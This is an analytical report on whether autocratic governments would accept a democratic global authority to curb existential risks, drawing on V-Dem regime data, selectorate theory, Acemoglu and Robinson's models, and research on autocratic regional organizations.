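# Would autocracies accept a democratic global authority? Regime type and cooperation on existential risk

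## What a democratic global authority would be, and why autocracies matter to it

A democratic global authority would be a body above states that makes binding decisions on a list of global issues and answers to the world's citizens, directly or through representatives. No such body has existed. Some past empires ruled most of the world their subjects knew about, but none rested on citizenship, representation or accountability in the modern sense (Koenig-Archibugi, 2011, *Is global democracy possible?*). The idea is old. Anacharsis Cloots, a Prussian who sat in the French revolutionary Convention, wanted one republic of all individuals, with an assembly elected from every part of the globe. Between the 1930s and the 1950s, Einstein, Nehru and Churchill supported world government (Koenig-Archibugi, 2024, *The Universal Republic*).

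Some of the dangers that motivate present-day proposals are existential risks, meaning risks of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. Nuclear war, engineered pandemics and advanced AI are the usual candidates. In each case, one state can cause harm that every state then bears. A trade agreement among half the world's states still gives those states much of what they wanted, but a ban on a dangerous line of virus research is much less useful if the accident happens in a country that never signed.

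An authority that leaves out some powerful states would reduce risk less, but how much less depends on the case and is easy to overstate. Suppose that ten states could each cause a global disaster, each with an independent 2 per cent chance per year. The chance that at least one does so in a given year is about 18 per cent. If nine of the ten adopt a rule that removes their share of the risk, the figure drops to 2 per cent, so even an incomplete rule can remove most of the risk. The case for including every powerful state is stronger where two or three states carry most of the risk, or where a state outside the rule gains from the restraint of those inside it, leading them to abandon that restraint too. Both conditions plausibly hold for nuclear weapons and the most advanced AI, and several of the states that matter there are autocracies.

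### Telling democracies from autocracies

A state's regime type is the way its rulers gain and keep power. In this report, a democracy is a state whose citizens have free speech and association and can remove their rulers through free, fair and regular elections. An autocracy is a state whose citizens cannot remove their rulers this way, whether one person, a party, an army or a royal family runs it.

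Constitutions are a poor guide to whether a state is a democracy, since most states, including many autocracies, now hold multiparty elections by law. *Regimes of the World (RoW)* (Lührmann, Tannenberg and Lindberg, 2018) therefore classifies states by whether rulers are accountable to citizens through elections in practice. Its criteria come from the political theorist Robert Dahl, who held that a democracy needs elected officials, free and fair elections, freedom of expression, alternative sources of information, freedom to form associations, and inclusive citizenship.

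Much of the research on regime type uses data from Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a project with an institute in Gothenburg for which thousands of scholars and country experts rate states year by year. Its Electoral Democracy Index, also called the polyarchy index after Dahl's word for electoral democracy, combines 41 indicators into a score from 0 (not democratic) to 1 (fully democratic). Half of the score is a weighted average of components such as suffrage, clean elections and freedom of association. The other half is the product of those components, so a very low score on one of them sharply lowers the index. A state that scores 0 for freedom of association and 1 on every other component has a product of 0 and an average below 1, which puts its index below 0.5.

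Researchers commonly separate the two regime types at that same 0.5. Fairley, Pevehouse and colleagues (2025) count any state above it as a democracy in *Democracy, Autocracy, and International Organization Membership*, a study of which states belong to international organizations. These are standing bodies that states create, with or without the power to bind them. Lührmann and colleagues also require a democracy to score above 2, on scales from 0 to 4, for real multiparty competition and for elections whose irregularities did not change the outcome. They divide autocracies into electoral autocracies, which hold multiparty elections that fall short of the standard, and closed autocracies, which have no real contest for the top office. They divide democracies into liberal democracies, where courts and legislatures effectively check the executive, and electoral democracies, which meet the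 election standard but lack the full set of checks.

*Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) counts 92 autocracies and 87 democracies under this scheme at the end of 2025. Allowing for measurement error, the number of democracies could be anywhere from 74 to 95. About 6 billion people, 74 per cent of the world's population, live in autocracies, and closed autocracies alone have more inhabitants than all the democracies together. These population figures depend heavily on India. Our World in Data, using the same classification, puts the number of people with democratic rights at 3.9 billion in 2016 and 2.2 billion in 2025, and India's 1.4 billion people account for most of the difference.

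### Where the dangerous capabilities are

Nine states have nuclear weapons, and Nord and colleagues class four of them as democracies and five as autocracies. They count France as a liberal democracy, and the United States, the United Kingdom and Israel (which has never confirmed its arsenal) as electoral democracies. They count Russia, India and Pakistan as electoral autocracies, and China and North Korea as closed autocracies. Most of the companies that build the most capable AI systems are also in one democracy and one autocracy, the United States and China. Engineered pandemics involve many more countries, because dozens have competent laboratories.

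India's classification is the most open to argument. V-Dem's figures put it clear of the grey zone, so the dispute is over which rule to use rather than measurement error. An older rule, from Cheibub, Gandhi and Vreeland, calls a state a democracy if it has more than one legal party, an elected legislature and executive, and at least one change of power under the same rules that brought the losing side to office. India passes because its governing coalition lost the 2014 election and left office, so using this rule would move a sixth of humanity and a nuclear arsenal from the autocracies to the democracies. Lührmann and colleagues reply that having two legal parties hardly guarantees a real contest, and that incumbents sometimes lose manipulated elections too.

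The United States raises a different difficulty because its score is changing. It fell from 0.84 to 0.74 on the electoral index during 2025, and the country lost its rank as a liberal democracy for the first time in over 50 years. It remains well above 0.5, partly because V-Dem re-scores most indicators of election quality only in election years. In a commentary printed with the report by Nord and colleagues, four of V-Dem's five principal investigators stand by the data but call the breakpoints between categories arbitrary, because states in the same category can be quite different and states in different categories quite similar. This seems right. The 0.5 line is convenient for counting, but it gives no reason to expect a government at 0.48 to treat an inspector differently from one at 0.52.

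### Four levels of authority

"Global authority" can mean anything from a hotline to a world parliament, and a ruler who accepts a hotline may still refuse a parliament. Four levels of authority cover most of this range.

1. Exchange of information. Governments tell one another about accidents, outbreaks or tests, and each decides alone what to do with the news. The 1986 convention on early notification of nuclear accidents works in this way.
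2. A treaty with inspection. Governments accept a rule whose text they have read in advance and let outsiders check that they keep it, as parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention do. They give up some secrecy, but new duties normally need their consent.
3. An agency that decides by majority. Governments hand it a field of decisions, and a government that loses the vote has to obey all the same. The United Nations Security Council comes near this, except that each of its five permanent members has a veto.
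4. An elected authority with powers of its own. Citizens choose its members, and it makes and enforces rules without asking governments each time. The European Parliament has some of these features on a regional scale. No global body has them.

The biggest step is from inspection to majority decision. A state can delegate decisions to a body that no single state controls without taking that step. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Global Democracy* entry points out, it may keep control through a veto, whereas under "pooling" the other members can override it. Sovereignty costs are the freedom of action a government loses, at home or abroad. They generally rise from level to level, though not for every government or subject. A ruler with much to hide may find one inspector at a military laboratory harder to accept than a lost vote on reactor standards.

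Democracies sometimes balk too. Fairley and colleagues list the United States' withdrawals from the World Health Organization and the Paris climate agreement, neither of which could outvote it on its own policies, as an agency that decides by majority vote could.

### Two definitions, and where they fall

Koenig-Archibugi's 2011 definition of global democracy has seven parts. The system must cover all regions of the world. Supranational bodies must have the power to make binding decisions on a specified list of global issues. Their members must represent groups of citizens and answer to them, through elections or another formal and transparent method of delegation. The system must promote the equal representation of all world citizens, alongside other principles such as a balance among territories. Decision rules may vary, but small minorities get no veto unless it protects a legitimate vital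 interest, as determined by an impartial party. Independent courts must resolve conflicts under constitutional rules. The system must also have robust means of securing compliance, which need not include central control of armed force.

This definition covers more than the elected authority in the list above. A majority agency could meet it without a worldwide election if elected governments appointed its members openly and the agency was subject to courts. The usual majority agency could not meet it, because each government sends whomever it likes. An autocracy's delegate answers to the ruler, and no group of citizens can hold that delegate to account.

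The "universal republic" of the 2024 book is at the top of the scale. It is a state, which makes binding rules on an important range of issues, enforces them by coercion where necessary, and raises taxes. It is democratic by Dahl's conditions, and its citizens deal with it directly as well as through their national governments. It is federal, so most decisions stay at national level or below, under a constitution that the centre cannot change alone. It also aims to be globally inclusive, which is the feature that makes autocracies relevant.

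The republic can be inclusive without having every population as a member from the first day. Koenig-Archibugi requires that it be open, on equal terms, to every population that wishes to join, as long as free and fair elections choose that population's representatives in the republic's institutions. The condition does not directly cover domestic elections, so an autocrat could meet it on paper by letting people vote freely only for the world assembly, though probably no ruler would think that safe. The republic must also command enough resources to protect its citizens from coercion and harm caused by outsiders, which requires a "critical mass" of member states. A critical mass may well be enough against an invading army, but wealth and numbers help much less against a virus that escapes from a laboratory abroad. For existential risks, the critical mass therefore has to include the dangerous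 states or be able to restrain them from outside.

If citizens can influence world affairs only through their national governments, people without a vote at home have no say abroad either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises this objection to schemes that rely on democratic states to represent their citizens, noting that about half of all states are democratic. But by V-Dem's figures for 2025, three in four people live in autocracies. These people would have no voice in a global authority that excluded their governments, and admitting those governments would only represent their rulers.

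### Joining, complying, and staying democratic

People who ask whether autocracies would accept a global authority often conflate three questions: whether an autocracy would join, whether it would comply after joining, and whether the authority would remain democratic with autocracies as members.

Whether autocracies would join, whether they would comply, and whether the authority would stay democratic are separate questions. A ruler may sign because he expects to cheat undetected, in which case signing is no evidence that he will comply. Another may refuse to sign and still avoid the dangerous activity because it frightens him too. An authority can also stop being democratic while every member fully obeys it. If each of the 179 states in V-Dem's count sent one delegate, and autocratic governments picked theirs, 92 delegates would be chosen by rulers whom voters cannot remove. If seats were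 allocated by population, the share would be about three quarters.

How much each question matters also depends on the level of authority. For an exchange of information, it hardly matters whether the body is democratic. Almost all that matters is whether governments comply, for example by reporting an outbreak promptly. For an elected authority, holding free elections is a condition of entry, so the ruler's decision to join and the authority's democratic character are almost the same question. Koenig-Archibugi makes a related distinction between achievability, which is whether any path leads from the present to a universal republic, and viability, which is whether the republic would last and work as intended. Whether autocracies would join affects achievability, while the other two questions mainly affect viability.

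Classic opinions on whether states would join a global authority are pessimistic. Immanuel Kant thought that reason demanded a world republic but settled for a "negative surrogate", a voluntary association of free states without coercive powers. In Koenig-Archibugi's reading, he did so at least partly because states "do not at all want" a world republic. Hedley Bull, a theorist of international relations, wrote in 1977 that there was "not the slightest evidence" that sovereign states would agree in that century to a world government founded on consent. Both were writing about states in general, including democracies, so an autocrat's refusal would need a special explanation only if autocrats have reasons to refuse that elected leaders lack.

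## Why rulers resist authority above them

Explanations of why autocrats resist authority above them usually start with how they stay in office. The best known is selectorate theory, which Bueno de Mesquita, Smith and colleagues (2005) set out in *The Logic of Political Survival*, first published in 2003. They assume that every leader, elected or not, wants above all to keep the job, and they ask whose support he needs to keep it.

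### Paying the people who keep a ruler in power

Selectorate theory distinguishes two groups. The selectorate is everyone with some chance of becoming one of the ruler's essential supporters. The winning coalition is the smaller group whose support he must keep to stay in power. *Political Competition and Economic Growth* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2001) puts the selectorate at 197 barons and the pope when Richard I of England died in 1199. In a modern democracy, the selectorate is all voters, and the winning coalition is the large share of them who elected the winner. Saddam Hussein's Iraq also had universal suffrage, but Hussein needed the support of only the Republican Guard and his own clan.

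A leader can spend money on public goods, which benefit everybody, or on private goods, such as contracts, licence to take bribes and protection from the law, which go only to his coalition of supporters. Which works better depends on how many supporters he needs. Suppose he has a billion dollars to spend. If he needs 1,000 supporters, he can give each of them a million dollars, which is more than any public service could be worth to them. With 10 million supporters, each would get only 100 dollars, so they would gain more if he spent the money on a clean water supply worth 300 dollars to every inhabitant.

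How a ruler governs can depend on whose support he needs, whatever his character. In Belgium, Leopold II depended on an elected government and backed public works and laws to protect working women and children. In the Congo, which he owned personally, he depended on a hired armed force, and as many as 10 million people may have died under his system of slave labour.

A small coalition also tends to be loyal. A rival can promise the ruler's supporters more money now, but he cannot credibly promise to keep any particular supporter after he wins. When millions of people could fill a few hundred places in the coalition, a supporter would probably lose his by defecting, so he stays with the ruler even if the country is doing badly.

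Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues tested this against how long leaders stayed in office. They took a large black-market premium on foreign currency as a sign of private favours, since insiders can buy currency at the official rate and sell it at the street rate. Among small-coalition leaders, one in ten of those with very large premiums lasted at least 19 years, against 13.5 years for those who delivered peace and fast growth. Among large-coalition leaders, the equivalent figures were 8 years with very large premiums and 12.5 with peace and fast growth. A ruler who is already safe can steal more freely, so this does not show that corruption keeps autocrats in office. Small-coalition leaders who delivered peace and growth also survived slightly better at first, with half lasting at least 5 years, against 4 for those with very large premiums.

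The theory's measurements are weak. Its index of coalition size combines four features of a regime, and its creators called their measures "crude and primitive". *Power Tool or Dull Blade?*, an article on applying the theory to autocracies, questions whether "selectorate" and "winning coalition" mean much where no working rules govern who takes over. Randall Holcombe, who reviewed the book favourably for the Independent Institute, thought that some of its extensions explained events after the fact. The claim about economic growth has also changed. The 2001 article reported average growth of 3.04 per cent a year under the most democratic leaders and 1.78 per cent under the most autocratic. In Growth Lab's *Political Favoritism and Regime Stability* (2022), the transcript of a talk by Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, coalition size has no significant effect on the rate of growth, only on how much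 growth varies. Both sources link small coalitions to private favours and corruption, and the argument about outside authority depends only on that finding.

If this account is right, an outside authority can endanger a ruler without intending to remove him. Auditors who trace public money find the payments to his supporters. A court he does not control can convict a general he has promised to protect. Open information and free assembly help people who dislike him find one another and act together. In the same talk, Smith described free assembly as a danger to a ruler for roughly this reason. Fairley and colleagues note that sanctions by an international organization may also leave an autocrat with less to hand out to his core supporters, even when they do not threaten him directly.

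The ruler's supporters stay because they expect the payments to continue, so an agreement that would cut the payments in five years could weaken him as soon as he signs it.

### Blocking changes that would help everyone

Several nineteenth-century monarchies resisted railways and factories. Acemoglu and Robinson (2006), in *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective*, explain this by a "political replacement effect", in which rulers block changes that would benefit society, and even raise their own tax revenue, if the changes make them more likely to lose power.

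In their model, a ruler first decides whether to adopt a new technology or institution that would multiply output by α. Citizens then learn how costly it would be to replace him and decide whether to do so. If he adopts the change, he keeps power with probability ½ + μ, where μ measures how secure he is. If he blocks it, he keeps power with probability ½ + γμ − (α − 1). Both probabilities are capped between 0 and 1. The factor γ, which is at least 1, represents his extra security when nothing disturbs the existing order. The model subtracts α − 1 because citizens hold it against him when he withholds a gain that a successor would deliver. He adopts the change if α times the first probability is at least as large as the second.

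Invented values of α = 1.1 (a 10 per cent gain in output) and γ = 2 make the result easier to see.

| Security of the ruler (μ) | Chance of keeping power if he adopts | Chance if he blocks | What he does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 40% | adopts |
| 0.3 | 80% | 100% | blocks |
| 0.45 | 95% | 100% | adopts |

Resistance is therefore strongest among rulers who are neither very secure nor very insecure. A ruler with strong competitors adopts the change because he will probably fall if he doesn't. A very secure ruler adopts it because 10 per cent more revenue outweighs a small extra risk of losing power. A ruler in between blocks it because he is safe as long as nothing changes.

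Acemoglu and Robinson apply this theory to European history. The British landed aristocracy, protected by the House of Lords, was secure enough to allow industrialization, and it then gave up power so gradually that it remained strong for about another century. The economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron wrote that the authorities in Austria-Hungary came to see railways as "carriers of the dreaded revolution". The Russian court also opposed railways. On an index of industrial output per head where Britain in 1900 is 100, Russia rose from 8 in 1860 to 20 in 1913, while Germany rose from 15 to 85. When Russia did industrialize, unrest in the cities helped bring on the revolution of 1905, so the court's fear was reasonable. Acemoglu and Robinson call these interpretations speculative. A monarch's security is also hard to measure except by his actions, so the theory is easy to fit to past cases.

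Two further results are relevant to global authority. Rulers block development more when office brings them larger rents, meaning income they would lose with the job, such as the yield of feudal land. They block it less when a foreign power threatens them, because a backward country is easier to invade. Russia began to allow development after its defeat in the Crimean War, as did Japan after American warships appeared off its coast.

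The μ in the model is the security that a ruler still has after the change, so an autocrat who is very secure today would not necessarily accept a democratic global authority. British landowners kept the House of Lords when the railways came. But a ruler whose security depends on the absence of free elections has nothing comparable left once they are introduced, however safe he was before. The result does carry over to a narrower rule, such as one about laboratories, where one should expect more trouble from a shaky regime than from a well-established one.

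A foreign threat can make a ruler either more or less willing to accept a global authority. A shared catastrophe would end his reign, as an invasion would, so the threat of one ought to soften his resistance. But a ruler who fears a rival's army also has a reason to refuse limits on any weapon that the rival might secretly keep.

### Why a ruler cannot simply be bought out

If the world gains a great deal when a ruler gives way, it could in principle share the gain with him and leave everyone better off. The Coase theorem in economics holds that people who can bargain freely and enforce their bargains will settle on whatever produces the largest total benefit, no matter who held which rights at the start. In *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?* (2003), Daron Acemoglu argues that politics does not work this way because nobody can enforce the bargain.

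A ruler who gives up power in return for a promise cannot be sure the promise will be kept. Suppose he agrees to leave in return for a pension and immunity from prosecution. His successors must honor the deal after he has gone, when they control the treasury and the courts and no longer need anything from him. If he is paid in advance, he has both the money and the army, and can break his own promise to leave. This is why Acemoglu and Robinson argue that rulers care much more about losing power than about losing money, which they can recover through taxes as long as they stay in power.

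*The Political Coase Theorem* offers some experimental support. In its laboratory experiment, giving players more opportunities to commit themselves led to better outcomes for the group, even when using those opportunities meant redistributing political power. The players did not risk prison, as heads of state might, so the result supports the logic but provides little evidence of how strong the effect is among actual rulers.

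Rulers sometimes accept exile. It has been the second most common fate of political leaders after leaving office over the past 140 years, according to Krcmaric's *I'll Be Back?*. Idi Amin of Uganda fled in 1979 and lived comfortably in Saudi Arabia until he died. Several states offered Muammar Gaddafi of Libya sanctuary in 2011, but he fought to the death. Krcmaric uses the two cases to ask what changed between 1979 and 2011. One popular suggestion is that the rise of international criminal courts made promises of a quiet retirement harder to believe.

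A dictator who gives up power in exchange for immunity might not be able to rely on a democratic global authority to guarantee the deal, even though the authority would outlast any national government. It would answer to the world's citizens, who may detest the deal. A later majority could decide that the immunity had been a mistake, and the former dictator would have no more power over that majority than over his successors at home. Safeguards might reduce this risk, but someone would have to be able to enforce them against the authority itself.

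### When joining pays for the ruler

These arguments fit into one inequality. What follows is an illustration with invented numbers and no attempt to describe a real ruler. Let a catastrophe be worth 0 to him, because he dies in it. Let L be the value of his life out of office, and R what office adds to that. Let q be the chance of catastrophe and s his chance of keeping power, with a 1 after the letter if he joins the authority and a 0 if he stays out. He joins if

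(1 − q1)(s1·R + L) > (1 − q0)(s0·R + L).

Each side of the inequality is the ruler's chance of surviving the danger multiplied by the average value of his life if he does. In this example, R = 10 and L = 2, so office is most of what he has. The chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent if he stays out and 2 per cent if he joins (q0 = 0.10, q1 = 0.02), and his chance of keeping power outside is 90 per cent (s0 = 0.90). The right-hand side is then 0.90 × 11 = 9.9, and he gains by joining only if his chance of keeping power inside, s1, exceeds about 0.81. He will therefore accept a fall of at most about 9 percentage points in his chance of keeping power in return for a fall of 8 points in the chance of catastrophe. If q0 is instead 0.50, he gains by joining as long as s1 exceeds about 0.36.

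The split between R and L matters as much as the danger. Suppose office adds only 2 to a private life worth 10, so being in power is still worth 12 in total. The threshold drops from 0.81 to about 0.42, because a leader who will be comfortable after leaving office has less to lose by risking the job. If losing office means death, L is 0 and the threshold rises to about 0.83.

### What the ruler believes, and what others do

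The q0 in the inequality is the ruler's own estimate, and he may be badly informed. Egorov and Sonin (2026), in *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?*, model a dictator who picks an adviser to tell him whether his regime is in danger. A competent adviser can tell when the regime is about to fall, so he knows when he would gain by falsely reassuring the dictator and joining the other side. A less competent adviser cannot tell, and stays loyal because betrayal is too risky. A dictator who has repressed his opponents expects harsh treatment if he falls, so he values loyalty over competence and ends up in what Egorov and Sonin call an "informational bubble".

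They connect this with the 2022 invasion of Ukraine and write that Putin ignored expert advice that did not support the war. They concede that the evidence about his decision-making is anecdotal. Their model is about threats to the regime, but they expect the incompetence to spread to other decisions, which could well include decisions about viruses or AI. Bad advice can lead such a ruler to overestimate the risk of a catastrophe as well as underestimate it, and a ruler who overestimates it would join a global authority too readily. The argument predicts complacency only if we also assume that advisers dislike bringing bad news, which is plausible under such a ruler.

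Free-riding lowers q0 even for a ruler with perfect information, because what matters to him is the risk that remains if he stays out. In the earlier example, ten states each carry a 2 per cent yearly risk until they join. If the other nine will join whatever he does, staying out leaves a risk of only 2 per cent, and with the same R, L and s0 he joins only if s1 is above about 0.88. If the other nine would all refuse without him, staying out leaves a risk of about 18 per cent, and the threshold drops to 0.70.

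The gap between these two figures measures the temptation to let others do the work, which elected leaders feel too. The gap is smaller for a state that causes much of the danger itself, because other states cannot remove that part for it. So for nuclear weapons or the most advanced AI, the governments whose membership matters most also have the least room to free-ride. This assumes that they believe the danger is real, which is a large assumption.

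### Does a danger that would kill the ruler change his mind?

A ruler may refuse an authority that would prevent extinction, even if he understands that he would have nothing left to rule. The inequality already accounts for this by setting the value of catastrophe to 0, and it still implies refusal in many cases.

The reason is that the ruler compares two ways of losing everything. This is clearest when L is 0, because a coup and extinction are then equally bad for him and he wants only the best chance of escaping both. His calculation leaves out the eight billion other people extinction would kill. He becomes easier to persuade if he cares about his children or his country, because their loss then counts too, and harder to persuade if he expects to survive the disaster in a bunker.

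For a ruler, losing power and human extinction also differ in how soon they come and how familiar they are. He has seen other rulers fall and may have overthrown one himself, but human extinction has never happened. A danger twenty years away matters little to a man of seventy-five. But an autocrat has more reason to think in decades than an elected politician with the same selfish motives. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that a quarter of autocrats stay in office for more than eight years, while almost no democratic leaders do, and nearly half of democratic leaders are gone within about a year.

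A mortal danger can overturn the argument, but only if it is large, the ruler believes in it, and his decision makes a real difference to it. If staying out made catastrophe certain (q0 = 1), he would accept any authority, since staying out would leave him nothing. The lowest q0 at which he would still accept depends on what the authority would do to his hold on power.

### Powers that threaten a regime and powers that may not

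Suppose the ruler in the illustration receives two offers. One is a limit on a single line of virus research, which would lower his chance of keeping power from 0.90 to 0.88. The other is an authority freely elected by his citizens, which would lower it to 0.30. Either would reduce the chance of catastrophe to 2 per cent. He accepts the research limit if he thinks the chance of catastrophe if he stays out is at least about 4 per cent, but he accepts the elected authority only if he thinks it is at least about 55 per cent.

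The figures are invented, but it is easy to see why the two might be so far apart. To hold a free election for a world assembly, a ruler has to let candidates campaign, parties organize and newspapers report the count. He would be training an opposition, and the winner could claim a mandate that the ruler himself lacks. Rights of association and an uncensored press do the same thing more slowly. These are exactly the features that make a global authority democratic, so the more democratic the authority is, the more it asks of an autocrat. (Dictatorships have signed human rights treaties all the same, but what matters here is whether anyone can enforce the right against the ruler.)

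Limits on a single technology need not threaten a ruler's hold on power. If a government closes a handful of pathogen laboratories, no one gains a political platform, and few people in the winning coalition lose income. But technical rules can still bring inspectors into military sites, which may partly explain why the Soviet Union refused international atomic control in 1946. The ruler may also use the technology to stay in power, or his supporters may get rich from it. Both could be true of advanced AI, since a government can use it to watch its citizens and officials, and the firms that build it may belong to people whose support the ruler needs. A limit on the size of AI systems would then weaken him more than a limit on virus research, even if neither agreement mentioned politics.

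A rule's effect on the ruler's coalition is a better guide to whether a ruler will resist it than the rule's subject. In a corrupt regime, an audit of the health ministry's spending may be more dangerous to the ruler than a ban on an entire class of weapons.

### Elected leaders guard their power too

The argument so far does not depend on autocrats having a special taste for power. Bueno de Mesquita said in the Growth Lab talk that leaders would always prefer a smaller winning coalition, though some widen it when they foresee an uprising, as Jerry Rawlings did in Ghana. An elected leader who is trying to control the courts at home will not welcome a foreign court either.

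Democracies have long resisted authority above them. Fairley and colleagues list Argentina, Brazil, the Philippines, South Africa and the United Kingdom among those that have recently left or considered leaving major international organizations. They also recall American isolationism between the world wars and French opposition to supranational European integration in the 1960s. Populist politicians tell voters that the gains from international organizations go to elites or to other countries. Fairley and colleagues cite research finding that criticism of these organizations influences citizens more than explanations of their benefits do.

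Whether political competition leads a democracy to accept a global authority depends on what its voters want. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model of the replacement effect, strong competition makes a leader adopt beneficial changes because citizens can see the benefit and will punish him for withholding it. But if voters believe that a global authority would cost them money and reduce their self-government, the same competition makes him refuse it. He may have to do so even if he privately thinks the authority is necessary.

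Autocrats still have a specific reason to resist, because free elections, independent courts and open criticism would be a new danger to them, while elected leaders already live with all three. A world assembly with members elected from an elected leader's country might overrule him on matters he cares about, but his citizens already know they can vote a government out. In terms of the inequality, the powers that would reduce an autocrat's s1 the most would leave an elected leader's s1 close to his s0. An elected leader would also lose if the authority could tax or overrule national law, and he may object to those powers as strongly as an autocrat would.

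Democratic and autocratic leaders also differ in what happens to them after they lose office. An elected leader who loses usually returns to private life, while rulers who fall to a coup or a revolt often end up in exile, in prison or dead. Debs and Goemans, in *Regime Type, the Fate of Leaders, and War*, argue that leaders make more concessions in a dispute when its outcome affects their tenure less and when losing office is less punishing, and that this helps to explain why democracies rarely fight one another. It is a reasonable guess that the same applies to accepting a global authority, but their subject is war, and accepting an authority is a more lasting concession.

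They also report that the theory predicts which kinds of non-democratic regime get into wars, which suggests that autocracies differ in the same respect. Leaders have a higher L in a party that lets them retire in comfort than in a one-man regime whose ruler has jailed everyone who might succeed him. If both governments face the same treaty and believe in the same danger, the party should be easier to persuade to join.

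## Why autocracies join international bodies anyway

Autocratic governments have reasons to resist outside authority, yet they belong to many international organizations and have founded dozens of their own. In *Dictators' clubs*, Debre counts about 35 regional organizations that authoritarian governments dominate today, almost twice the number of democratic ones. The oldest, the Arab League, dates from 1945. These rulers either get something from membership that outweighs the freedom they give up, or give up very little freedom by joining.

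### Help with staying in power

Maria Debre, a German political scientist, argues in her book *The Dictators' Club* (2025) that regional organizations help their autocratic members' regimes survive. She studied 119 autocratic regimes in 72 regional organizations between 1945 and 2020, according to a review in the CIA journal Studies in Intelligence (2025). Regimes with more autocratic partners were less likely to give way to a democracy, but just as likely as other regimes to give way to another autocracy.

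Debre estimates that regimes survive for about 40 years on average, and for almost 70 when they belong to a club with a critical mass of authoritarian members. In an interview, *Five Questions on How Dictators' Clubs are Defending Autocracy* (2025), she also says that membership of a highly autocratic club raises a regime's chances of survival more than sixfold. This is hard to reconcile with her more cautious estimate in years, because a regime whose yearly risk of falling dropped to a sixth should last about six times as long, and 70 years is less than twice 40.

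Regional organizations help autocratic rulers with money, security, legitimacy and protection from foreign pressure. *Stabilizing Authoritarian Rule* (Cottiero and Haggard, 2022) describes how the Gulf Cooperation Council, whose members are all monarchies, sent a Saudi-led force to Bahrain during mass protests in 2011 and promised Bahrain and Oman at least 10 billion dollars each over ten years. The Shanghai Cooperation Organization, which China and Russia founded with four Central Asian states, has helped China pursue Uyghurs abroad. In 2014, Arab League observers in Egypt endorsed the flawed election of the general who had led a coup. When donors cut aid to Nicaragua to punish its government for undermining democracy, the Venezuelan-led organization ALBA supplied money instead. President Daniel Ortega said that this "frees us from any sanctions".

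Clubs also restrain their democratic members. After Zimbabwe's violent election of 2008, Zambia wanted the Southern African Development Community (SADC) to act, and even proposed military intervention. SADC instead blocked the publication of independent election reports and helped broker a deal that kept Robert Mugabe in office. Its members also dismantled its human rights court after the court ruled against his government. But when Mugabe's army removed him in 2017, SADC did not intervene, because his party remained in power. Debre concludes that clubs protect regimes rather than individual leaders.

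Joining an international body raises a ruler's chance of keeping power, so by the inequality in the previous section, he benefits from joining even if the body does nothing about any catastrophe. The benefit is smaller for a ruler who fears his generals more than his citizens.

Cottiero and Haggard ask whether these memberships also make a country less democratic. They study 205 authoritarian governments in 103 countries between 1951 and 2010. For each country and year, they average the V-Dem democracy scores of its partners in each regional organization it belongs to, then average across the organizations. They also control for their estimate of how likely each government was to choose autocratic partners.

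Governments whose partners were more autocratic became less democratic. If partners' scores were lower by one standard deviation (0.187 on V-Dem's index), the country's own score fell by an extra 0.007 within one year and 0.031 within five. The five-year figure is about a third of the fall in the United States' score in 2025 alone. Cottiero and Haggard found no such relationship among democracies, as they had expected. The result disappears when they give richer partners more weight, which they attribute to the concentration of wealth in democracies. Selection is a bigger worry, because a ruler planning a crackdown may look for like-minded partners first, and a statistical correction can account for this only if the data contain some sign of his plans.

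To see how the organizations might have this effect, Cottiero and Haggard examined the 29 whose members' average score never reached 0.5. Of these, 24 had agreements on police cooperation, 20 had sent election observers, 19 gave members grants or loans, and 12 had intervened militarily in a member state. These activities were more common among these 29 than in a wider sample of authoritarian organizations. However, the study does not compare them with democratic organizations, and the European Union also has police cooperation and development funds. Tony Sutton, who reviewed Debre's book for Studies in Intelligence, has a similar doubt about her case studies, because it is often unclear whether a regime needed an organization or whether one rich neighbour would have done as well.

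### Choosing partners of the same kind

Autocracies may also join organizations because of who is already in them. Tallberg and Vikberg (2025), in *Autocratic and Democratic Clubs*, study this in organizations that existed between 1925 and 2010. They calculate the share of each organization's members that are democracies, from 0 (all autocracies) to 1 (all democracies). If states cluster by regime type, many organizations will score near 0 or 1.

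Before 1945, organizations were spread fairly evenly across this range. During the Cold War they moved towards both ends, and after 1990 they stayed there but shifted towards the democratic end. In 2010, the OECD, whose members are mostly rich economies, had only democratic members, while the Intergovernmental Authority on Development in the Horn of Africa had only autocratic ones. Tallberg and Vikberg also count informal organizations, which governments set up without a binding treaty. Of the 214 active in 2010, 53 had only democratic members and nine had only autocratic ones.

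Clusters like these could arise by accident, because neighbours, allies and trading partners often have similar regimes. Tallberg and Vikberg therefore look at whether a state joined a given regional organization in a given year, and compare the same state and organization over time. They also account for alliances, trade and the regional make-up of the membership. A change from autocracy to democracy raised a state's yearly chance of joining an all-democratic organization by 0.8 percentage points, and the reverse change raised its chance of joining an all-autocratic one by 0.3 points. During the Cold War, the figures were 1.9 and 0.9 points.

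The effects look tiny because a state rarely joins a given organization in any one year. Over ten years, an extra 0.8 points a year adds up to roughly 8 points for each organization. For alliances to have the same effect, a state would need defence pacts with an extra 73 per cent of an organization's members.

Having a different kind of regime from most other members did not lead states to leave organizations. Tallberg and Vikberg suggest that states avoid joining organizations they might later want to leave, which would make such departures rare in the data.

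Tallberg and Vikberg offer three reasons why autocracies might prefer one another. Autocratic leaders face few constraints at home, so they can adjust a deal quickly when circumstances change. They can help one another resist democratic movements. They may also feel they belong together because they share a belief in strong central power and political stability. The statistics do not show which reason matters most, and some of the cases have little to do with protecting a regime. One example is the Philippines, which joined the Association of Natural Rubber Producing Countries in 2009 after its democracy had weakened.

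### Signing without complying

Dictatorships that practise torture are more likely to join the United Nations Convention against Torture than those that do not. The convention, adopted in 1984, bans torture and requires members to prosecute or extradite suspected torturers found on their territory.

James Vreeland's *Political Institutions and Human Rights* (2008) argues that power-sharing leads dictatorships both to torture more people and to sign treaties against torture, and that neither causes the other. Where a ruler allows no opposition parties, few people dare to defy him, so he has less occasion to torture anyone and no reason to make a gesture against torture. Where he allows several parties, more people criticize the regime, some go further than he will tolerate, and the police torture more of them. But the parties also have enough influence to press for concessions, and signing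 a treaty is a small one.

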